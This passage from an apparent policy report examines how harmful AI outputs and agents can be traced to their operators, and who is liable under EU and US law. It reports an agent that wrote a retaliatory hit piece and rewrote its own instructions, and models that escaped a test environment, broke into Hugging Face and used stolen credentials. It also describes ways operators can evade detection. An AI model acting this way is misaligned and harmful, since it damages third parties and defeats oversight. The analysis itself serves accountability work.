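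Short retention combined with preservation on notice comes closer to what he wants. The company deletes records by default but keeps the relevant ones once it learns of a claim. This works for the pharmacy's customer, who complains within days and can give the time of her conversation, so the company can save that entry and let the rest expire. It does not help the man with liver damage, who gives notice nine months later, after the company has deleted his records.

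Preserving logs on notice also works badly when the notice is broad. The publishers asked OpenAI to preserve outputs containing their content, and OpenAI answered in January 2025 that it had no technology for saving only those conversations. As a result, the court ordered it to save nearly everything. The later rule about accounts linked to named domains was much narrower, because OpenAI could identify those accounts without searching what people had written. Companies that can search their logs properly may therefore be able to preserve less.

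Courts can limit access to retained logs. They can require a specific reason for access, order identifying details removed and restrict how the parties use the data. In copyright litigation over ChatGPT, judges rejected OpenAI's proposal to run the search itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A company that searches its own logs decides what counts as a match, and the other side can't easily check what it missed.

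Removing identities suited a copyright case, but an incident investigator needs them to link a session to an account. A court could grant access in two stages. An independent expert would first search records without names, and the company would then reveal the account only for an entry that matched. Ojewale and colleagues add that access to the log should itself be logged, showing who viewed which entries.

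OpenAI states that it never logs prompts or answers for customers with zero data retention, so it would have none to produce if a court ordered it to. A hospital may have good reasons to buy such a service. But if the software firm bought it from the overflow company, the only copy of the answer would be in the software firm's own log, and the investigator would have no second log to compare it with.

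A host could store the time, account, version and a hash of each answer for several years, and delete the text after 30 days or never store it. If the man with liver damage produced his saved copy, the host could then confirm that this version had sent exactly those words to that account. An ordinary hash wouldn't protect short answers, because anyone who stole the log could hash guesses such as "Take 1 ml every six hours" and "Take 2 ml every six hours" until one matched. To prevent this, the host would need to include a secret key in the hash and store the key separately from the log. The method would also fail if he had retyped the answer with a single difference, and it couldn't recover the question he had asked.

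## Tracing an AI agent's actions to its operator

An investigator can use a log to identify the account behind an output only if they know whose log to search. The pharmacy's customer knew where to start because she had been on the pharmacy's website, but someone harmed by an AI agent may have no such clue. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as browsing, sending messages or running code. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it.

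An operator often runs an agent's software on their own computer or a rented server and uses a model hosted by someone else. The software sends the model whatever the agent has just read, the model returns the next action, and the software carries it out. If a misconfigured price-checking agent sends a pharmacy's website so many requests that the site goes down, the pharmacy sees the requests and the network address they came from. The model company sees the page text, the model's outputs and the account that made the calls, but not the requests reaching the pharmacy.

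*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither side can connect the agent to an account from its own records. The marks described earlier don't help much, because a request for a web page has no wording to watermark. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* notes that login and logging systems also assume an identifiable human is behind each online action.

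Investigators can still follow network addresses, payments and platform records, with court orders where necessary. Chocron and colleagues accept that this is enough for individual incidents, but they are concerned that each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them.

### The attack on a software maintainer

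Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the library on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly AI-generated, and that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* dates the incident to 11 February and records that the post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping".

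Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, and a reader showed him how to analyse the account's GitHub activity. He published the results on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that software was acting on its own then. But the activity data couldn't show who owned the agent or whether someone had told it to retaliate.

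He then appealed for the owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished. To prove ownership, they would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test proves control of an account without revealing a name, so it can't provide the last of the four links, from the account to a legal person.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. They said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a freely available agent program, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, but they didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

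Shambaugh still regards the operator as unverifiable. On The Shamblog, he puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He found some clues to the operator's location but withheld them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The tracing did not identify the operator by name, and most of what is known about the operator comes from their own statements.

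Even the operator couldn't fully say which version of the agent had been running. The agent was free to edit the file containing its standing instructions, which included lines about having strong opinions and not "stand[ing] down". The operator said they didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. If an agent can rewrite its own instructions, a release number recorded at setup doesn't describe the agent that later causes harm. To establish which version was running, someone would have to save a copy of the file each time it changed.

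### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an unusually full record of the attack, with more than 17,000 events. The company's staff used AI agents to analyse the log and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. They still didn't know which model the agent ran on, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. The company reported the intrusion to the police.

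Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had left a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

The two companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's models almost by accident. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their models' behaviour, but at first they saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials (access keys) among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI also reports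 that Hugging Face's investigation found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

Each company therefore held part of the evidence, and connecting the parts required a shared string of characters. Nobody matched the string until a week after the attack ended on 13 July. The match might have taken much longer if OpenAI hadn't noticed the alert or had chosen not to call.

### Identifiers issued in advance

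One remedy is to give each agent an identifier before it acts. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for individual "instances" of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. In their basic design, the company that runs the system assigns a code with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The code comes with further information, or links to it:

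- a description of the system and its test results
- a record of earlier incidents
- the identifiers of any instances that created this one, or that it created

The links between instances matter when an agent delegates work. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and it creates several sub-agents, perhaps running on different companies' models. The telephone service saves each sub-agent's identifier with the record of its call. After victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and the company running that agent can look up the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might identify the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so in this case identifiers may only save time.

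The identifier doesn't have to contain the user's name. The company can keep the link to the account in its own records, or reveal the name only to the authorities. Even so, websites could recognise the same identifier on each visit and build a profile of the person behind it, as they do with cookies.

Operators gain little from making their agents easier to trace, so the demand for identifiers has to come from others. Chan and colleagues expect it to come from governments, online services, and businesses that want to deal only with trusted agents. For example, a bank could require an identifier for large transfers, and a website could limit how many requests an unidentified agent may make. Chan and colleagues recommend introducing identifiers first for services that let an agent move money or contact people, but would still let agents without identifiers use services.

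A program gives its name to a website in a line of text called a "User-Agent" header. The header doesn't prove that the name is true, so an AI agent can present itself as an ordinary browser. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that its agent had broken the rules for these headers, according to National Law Review.

A digital signature would make such a false name easier to detect. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method in which the agent's software signs each web request and states where the website can find the matching public key. As with signed metadata, the key may belong to an AI company, in which case the investigator needs that company's records to find the customer. The document is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

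Of the standards already issued in 2026, a Chinese national series on connecting agents comes closest to an agent-identity standard. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* lists the series' seven parts, including one on identity codes and another on identity management. The series is voluntary guidance, but China's standards agency plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot projects.

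American work is at an earlier stage. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project will focus on agents inside a single organisation, which already controls them. That wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, who was dealing with a stranger's agent.

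A Senate bill would create a federal list of agent software providers that people could use to establish human ownership of an agent, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The bill would also have NIST find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing. They also note that there is no central authority over agents on the open internet.

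Chan and colleagues' basic identifier design would have worked poorly for the Rathbun agent. The agent started each session afresh and relied on saved files for its memory, so it would have received a new identifier every session. Whichever company's model it was using would have issued that identifier, so tracing the agent across sessions would have required linking identifiers from competing companies. AI Frontiers argues that an identity system must also track an agent's ancestry, because operators can copy, split or merge agents.

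### A signal placed where the agent will read it

The other remedy requires nothing from operators in advance. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plant a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. The agent's software passes the signal to the model, so it ends up in the model company's log next to an account. The search has four steps:

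1. The authorised party studies what the agent reads, chooses a signal and places it there. It can send a message to an agent that answers messages. Otherwise, it has to predict where the agent will go next.
2. It notes when the agent read the signal.
3. It sends the signal and a short time window to each model company that might be involved.
4. Each company searches the sessions that were active in that window. It can then warn or suspend the matching account, or disclose it through the proper legal process.

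The time window keeps the search manageable because the work depends on how many sessions were active then, rather than on the size of the whole log. The company does the searching, so the authorised party doesn't see unrelated customers' conversations.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, the signal can be a made-up reference code. In the tests, the search recovered every reference code that had been placed in a conversation and every random identifier that had reached the model in a hacking exercise. The main difficulty is getting the code to the model, because some agents strip or summarise web pages before passing them to the model. A code in the visible text is more likely to survive this than one in a hidden field.

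Rewriting a message removes the code, so for operators who may be hiding, Chocron and colleagues instead use traits of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. Any one trait is common, so the method relies on a combination, which is rarer. In the conversation test, the authorised party secretly chose five traits from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations. The company then looked for sessions with at least three of the five.

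| Setting | Material used | Unmarked sessions or pages | Traits needed | Marked items found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Synthetic chats of twelve turns | About 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 10,000 real pages, with traits added | About 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 15 purpose-built challenges | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

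These results come from a laboratory, not from a model company's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material to analyze and may have raised the detection rates. With only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, each false match raises the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches at a large company. If a million conversations were active in the window, a 1.5% rate would produce 15,000 of them. A stricter rule reduces false matches but also misses more real ones. Requiring all five traits on web pages, for instance, cut the false-match rate from 10.6% to 2.0% and the detection rate from 96.9% to 86.3%.

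It would be better to repeat the search with new traits, if the agent can be reached again. Suppose the same million accounts are active each time and false matches occur independently. After three rounds, the expected number of innocent accounts that match every time is:

1,000,000 × 0.015³ ≈ 3.4

The right account would have about a 90% chance of matching all three times (0.964³). In practice, some customers' conversations probably resemble the signals more often than others', so more innocent accounts would match. The result is a short list for an investigator, and suspending every account on it would punish innocent people.

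Operators can weaken the signal by altering what their agents read, and in tests this worked better the more they knew about the method. It reduced detection most in conversations and least on web pages, which tend to repeat the same information in several places. But the alterations can remove information the agent needs, which makes it worse at its task. Chocron and colleagues measured that loss at different settings from their main detection results, so exactly how much performance operators lose by evading detection is still uncertain.

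### Searching for text the agent has already read

An investigator may not need to plant a signal. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough piece of text can serve as one if it is unique within the time window. Any distinctive sentence Shambaugh wrote when he closed the code proposal would have qualified, as long as the agent passed it to a model. Model companies could have searched for that sentence in the text their models processed in the minutes before the agent replied. Switching between models wouldn't have defeated the search, since some company's model had to process the exchange, but the investigator would have had to ask several companies.

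Other people's agents might have read the same public page, but few would have read it during those minutes. The companies would also have had to search before deleting the text, which for OpenAI's API normally means within 30 days.

In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials served the same purpose as a planted signal, because they were unique strings that the agents had read and both companies ended up with copies. With an established channel for such requests, Hugging Face could have sent the cancelled credentials to the main model companies as soon as it had replaced them. OpenAI would have found the match only if its search had covered internal tests as well as customers' accounts.

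The case also exposes a weakness in the method. Chocron and colleagues assume that the model company searches honestly, but here the model company, OpenAI, was also the operator. OpenAI came forward on its own, but a company that wanted to stay quiet could report that it had found nothing, and the victim would have no way to check.

### Agents that run entirely on the operator's machine

The Rathbun agent's software ran on a machine the operator controlled, but it called models from several providers. If an operator also runs the model, no outside company has a log or can receive the signal. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. They argue that most capable agents, even those run by criminals, still depend on hosted models because these models are powerful and easy to use. One of their examples is an espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code and had about thirty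 targets.

That argument gets weaker as open-weight models improve. When Hugging Face analysed its attacker's log, the safety filters on commercial models blocked the work, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. If defenders can do demanding security work that way, attackers probably can too.

Identifiers could in principle cover these agents. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing them through an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the web address, not who the applicant is. With a similar identifier, a service could recognise an agent it had blocked, but it couldn't learn who the operator was from the identifier unless someone had checked the operator's identity.

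A service can refuse an agent that has no identifier, which gives operators a reason to get one if they want their agents to make payments or phone calls. Such a refusal wouldn't stop an intruder like the one at Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks in doesn't ask for access. If an agent runs on a private machine, investigators have to rely on the traces it leaves elsewhere, such as the account it posted from, the server it rented or the payment for that server.

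### Stolen accounts

An identifier or log entry can also lead to the wrong person. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left a database open, exposing 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let programs use accounts. Some private messages in the database contained OpenAI keys in plain text, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Anyone who copied a working key could have run an agent on the key owner's account, and OpenAI's log would have shown the owner's name.

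Signatures don't prevent this, because thieves can steal private keys too. A stolen identifier is also harder to spot than a copied serial number on a medicine pack, because an operator may have good reasons to run many copies of the same agent, so the same identifier can legitimately appear in two places at once. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on identifiers could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves, and they advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

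OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face incident in July, its models had used exposed credentials for other people's accounts on four services, one account on each. One account relayed the models' traffic and another stored data. An investigator who traced the traffic back to the relay would have reached an account holder who had nothing to do with the attack.

A signal search works somewhat better when the account is stolen. It finds the session in which the model read the signal, whoever owns the account, so the model company can stop the agent and warn the owner that someone else is using their key. To find the thief, the company would have to compare that session with the owner's normal use, for example by checking which network addresses the calls came from. If the calls came from a server the thief rented with a prepaid card, the company might be unable to identify the thief.

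## Which party must answer once the source is known

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that travellers could claim the reduction after flying, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, flew and applied for the reduction. The airline refused, though one of its representatives admitted by e-mail that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

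In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay its customer, Moffatt, 812.02 Canadian dollars. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

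Nobody examined the model, and Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers didn't need that information. Air Canada also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* carries little weight as a precedent. In a message to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

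### If the deployer pays anyway

*Moffatt* supports the view that an injured customer can simply claim against the company whose name is on the screen, which makes much of the tracing described so far seem unnecessary. By Rivers's reasoning, the pharmacy would be responsible for the 25 millilitres just as it would be for a misprint on its website. The pharmacy can also buy insurance.

This is right about the customer's first step, but the pharmacy then has a loss it may not have caused. To recover the money from the software firm, it will probably have to show what went wrong. The size of the claim also matters. An airline can pay $812, but a claim for permanent brain damage might bankrupt a single pharmacy, and then the customer herself would need a second company to sue.

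Compensation also does not help the software firm's other clients or their customers. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update its chatbot, but such an update fixes only one company's chatbot. Some victims, like Scott Shambaugh, cannot identify a deployer to claim compensation from.

### Who is liable in the EU

EU law is about to give injured people more companies to claim from. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It names software as a product and covers anything that goes on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which a correction in May 2026 moved by a day.)

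Compensation is available for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so an overdose would qualify but Moffatt's overpaid fare would not. Likewise, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

The company that develops a product and any company that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it both count as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and so can anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

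A defendant might reply that a dose is information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The chatbot case is probably different, because the complaint would be about software that produces wrong doses, and software is now a product. But no court has decided this, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to work out which software errors justify a claim.

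### Four findings about one overdose

Suppose the investigator has a complete trace. This time it shows that the software firm's own model wrote the answer, which rules out the overflow company. The laboratory released the open-weight model, the software firm trained it further, and the pharmacy added an instruction to leave out punctuation, because its website reads answers aloud and the voice had trouble with decimal points.

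To find out whose contribution mattered, the investigator can ask each model the dose question 10,000 times with the pharmacy's instruction and 10,000 times without it. The table uses invented figures to show how many times the answer is 25 under four possible findings.

| Finding | Laboratory's model | Laboratory's model with the instruction | Software firm's model | Software firm's model with the instruction |
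|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty base model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty modification | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty instruction | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Faulty combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the base model was faulty, the software firm still has to answer to the customer, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it builds into its product. The laboratory may be liable too, as the component's maker. The customer can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can seek to recover the money from the other under national law. No contract can limit what they owe the customer, but a contract between the companies may decide which of them finally bears the loss. If the model's licence disclaims all liability, the software firm could bear the whole loss.

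Under the directive, a company that counts as a manufacturer only because it modified a product can escape liability if the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. This defence suits a rebuilt car better than a retrained model, since further training can change every weight slightly, and it probably wouldn't help a firm that built the chatbot. The directive also offers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. But if one answer in 100 was wrong, a few hundred test questions would almost certainly have revealed the defect.

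If the software firm introduced the fault, for example by training the model on a misprinted dose table, the firm must answer for it. The laboratory can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the model. If the firm's training was also a "substantial modification", the firm counts as the manufacturer of the modified model. Unless product-safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The laboratory might still be liable, because a modification it "authorises or consents to" counts as within its control. Whether an open licence amounts to consent is uncertain.

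Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its name on one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The software firm's training would fall far short of that. The firm could therefore be the manufacturer when the customer claims compensation, while the laboratory remains the provider of the general-purpose model under the AI Act.

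If the fault lies in the pharmacy's instruction to drop decimal points from doses, the pharmacy must answer. It might count as a manufacturer because its name is on the chatbot, and if it doesn't, the customer can still sue it for carelessness under national law, much as Moffatt sued the airline. The software firm may also be liable, because the directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account and clients of a chatbot firm can be expected to write clumsy instructions. A medical chatbot that follows such an instruction may be defective for that reason alone. If it is, the firm can't reduce what it owes the customer by pointing to the pharmacy's mistake. The laboratory has the best defence of the three.

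The last row of the table is the hardest case. The software firm might have trained its model to follow clients' instructions more literally, so that it dropped decimal points where the original model would have kept them. Neither the training nor the client's instruction would have caused errors alone, so whichever one the investigator adds second appears to cause all 100. The trace is complete and the cause is known, but the investigator can't use these measurements to divide the blame. A court would have to decide who had a duty to test the two together, and the answer may depend on what the contract required.

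If both companies count as manufacturers under the directive, the customer avoids this problem because she can claim full compensation from either one. The companies would then have to settle it between themselves.

### Proof, disclosure and deadlines

Normally the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the directive, once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. It also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that kind of defect. A tenfold dosing error followed by an overdose might trigger these last two presumptions without anyone testing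 a model.

Under these rules, a defendant has to disclose only what is "at the defendant's disposal", so the pharmacy cannot hand over the software firm's log. It's unclear what happens if a firm deleted its log as a matter of routine before anyone complained. Courts must also keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

When no responsible company in the EU can be identified, the customer can ask the product's distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that can't do so within a month is itself liable. This is the food industry's one-step-back rule with a penalty added, and it also applies to some online marketplaces.

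An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company, so a slow trace doesn't by itself use up that time. The right to sue usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take long to appear. A claim could still be valid many years after the six-month minimum for keeping AI logs has passed.

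The old directive still applies to products already on the market. Suppose the chatbot went on sale in November 2026 and the software firm replaced its model in January 2027. The parties might dispute whether the January version is a new product, and which law applies could depend on the record of which version answered.

### Open-source models and late national laws

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". Charging nothing isn't enough to qualify, because the directive's definition of commercial supply includes supply free of charge. A student who shares a model as a hobby is exempt, but a company that releases an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services probably isn't. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who builds software, takes a similar but tentative view of free tools on a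 company's website. If the laboratory were exempt, the software firm would still be liable to the customer for the faulty base model, but it couldn't use the directive to make the laboratory share the cost.

EU countries have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too, according to Januschewsky, with a law that its parliament passed on 8 October. Austria finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

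Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) point out in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the delay affects injured people because the directive doesn't apply directly. In a country without a new law, the customer would generally have to sue the software firm under the old one. The national laws will also differ. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, which could include a searchable extract from a log. Finland's lets courts decide only how existing evidence is presented, and rules out fines to enforce such orders. But Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

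The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. For now, someone who loses only money because of an AI system has to rely on contracts and ordinary national law.

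### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's case. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

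The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with this argument and cited *Moffatt* as a case in which a defendant tried it. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI system. The final wording largely addresses that concern.

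AB 316 therefore rules out a defence that hadn't worked, but leaves open the harder question of how to divide the fault. In the pharmacy case, none of the three parties could blame the chatbot, but each could still blame the other two. The customer would still have to prove her case. Deployment logs and version records would be the main evidence for dividing the fault, so if anything, the law makes tracing more important to the companies.

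### Who hears about an incident

A lawsuit can take years, and other deployers need to know about a fault much sooner. Several laws require companies to report serious AI incidents to a public authority. The table compares Article 73 of the EU's AI Act with two state laws for developers of frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
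| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority | State Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Exact version | Not specified in the article | Not required | Not required |
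| Notice to other deployers | Not through the report | No | No |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed most of the rules for those, so it may have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission has drafted guidance and a report form. The RAISE Act's duties begin in January 2027, while SB 53 is already in force.

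Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This would help an investigator directly, because a software firm might otherwise fix the standing instructions before anyone could test the original ones.

None of the three laws would require a report about the pharmacy's customer. Her injury is serious enough for Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the chatbot probably isn't one. The state laws don't cover a wrong dose given to one person because they are aimed mainly at catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, and at cases such as a developer losing control of a model.

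A developer further up the chain might still have to report. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a form for these reports too and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The laboratory would have to report if its model were in this class, but it would first need to hear of the overdose. That news might have to come from a pharmacy that doesn't know the laboratory exists.

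Under SB 53, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could meet these requirements while identifying the model only by a name like "GPT-4o", and officials would then have to ask which version had failed.

In a food recall, the supplier identifies the lot and contacts the businesses that received it. An incident report about a pharmacy's AI chatbot goes to a government office, and other pharmacies using the same chatbot may not hear about it. California exempts these reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised annual summaries.

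Article 20 of the AI Act comes closer to a recall. A provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This duty depends on a breach, so an unexplained injury alone doesn't trigger it. The duty also doesn't cover a chatbot outside the high-risk category. The software firm would then have to decide whether to warn its other clients, and it would need to know which of them had run the faulty version.

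## What would make companies comply

The software firm could use a complete deployment log to see which clients to warn. The customer's lawyer could also use it to help prove that the firm's system wrote the answer. Unless the law requires a log or penalises its absence, a firm that expects lawsuits may be better off without one.

### When a log pays for itself

Suppose that each year the firm has a 5% chance of an incident that does $10 million of harm. Victims can prove the source 20% of the time without logs and 90% of the time with them, and the firm pays in full whenever they do. Logs cost $100,000 a year. The firm's expected yearly cost is:

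- without logs: 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 million = $100,000
- with logs: 0.05 × 0.9 × $10 million + $100,000 = $550,000

The firm saves $450,000 a year by keeping no records. Most of that saving comes at its victims' expense, because the firm compensates them for only a fifth of the $500,000 in harm expected each year.

Two changes together would lead the firm to keep logs. Courts could count missing records against the firm, so that it loses 95% of cases when it has no logs. Logs could also halve the firm's share of the blame by showing what the pharmacy or the overflow company did wrong.

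| Assumption | Cost without logs | Cost with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | $100,000 | $550,000 |
| Missing records count against the firm | $475,000 | $550,000 |
| Logs halve the firm's share of the blame | $100,000 | $325,000 |
| Both changes | $475,000 | $325,000 |

Neither change alone is enough. If the firm lost every case for lack of records, it would expect to pay $500,000, still less than $550,000. If logs cleared it of all blame, they would still cost $100,000, as much as it expects to pay without them. When courts count missing records against it, the firm gains from logs only if they reduce its share of the blame by more than a sixth.

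That reduction is the most doubtful assumption, because firms know something about their own conduct. A careful firm can expect to use its logs to shift blame onto others, but if a firm sent medical questions to a model it had never tested, it can expect claimants to use its logs to prove their case. The second row of the table applies to that firm. The firms most likely to cause harm therefore still have a reason to keep no logs. Courts also might not count missing records against a firm. The EU's new liability rules penalise a defendant that withholds evidence, but may not penalise one that deleted its logs on a routine schedule.

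The example also leaves out the firm's own uses for logs. If engineers used them to find faults early and cut the chance of an incident from 5% to 3%, the cost with logs would be $370,000 (0.03 × 0.9 × $10 million + $100,000). That is less than the $475,000 a firm without logs would face in the stricter courts, even if the logs shifted no blame.

### Why food firms trace, and where they stop

American food firms built most of their tracing systems for commercial reasons. Golan, Krissoff and colleagues interviewed people at packing plants, slaughterhouses, grain elevators and distribution centres for *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply*, a 2004 study for the US Department of Agriculture. Tracing helped firms distribute goods more cheaply, keep recalls small and charge more for qualities that shoppers can't see, such as whether coffee is fair trade.

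Food companies have traced their products only as precisely as was profitable. Fresh produce spoils quickly and varies in quality, so packers box and label it early, which makes it easier to trace. Grain companies mostly trace grain back only as far as the elevator, which stores crops from many farms and checks their quality.

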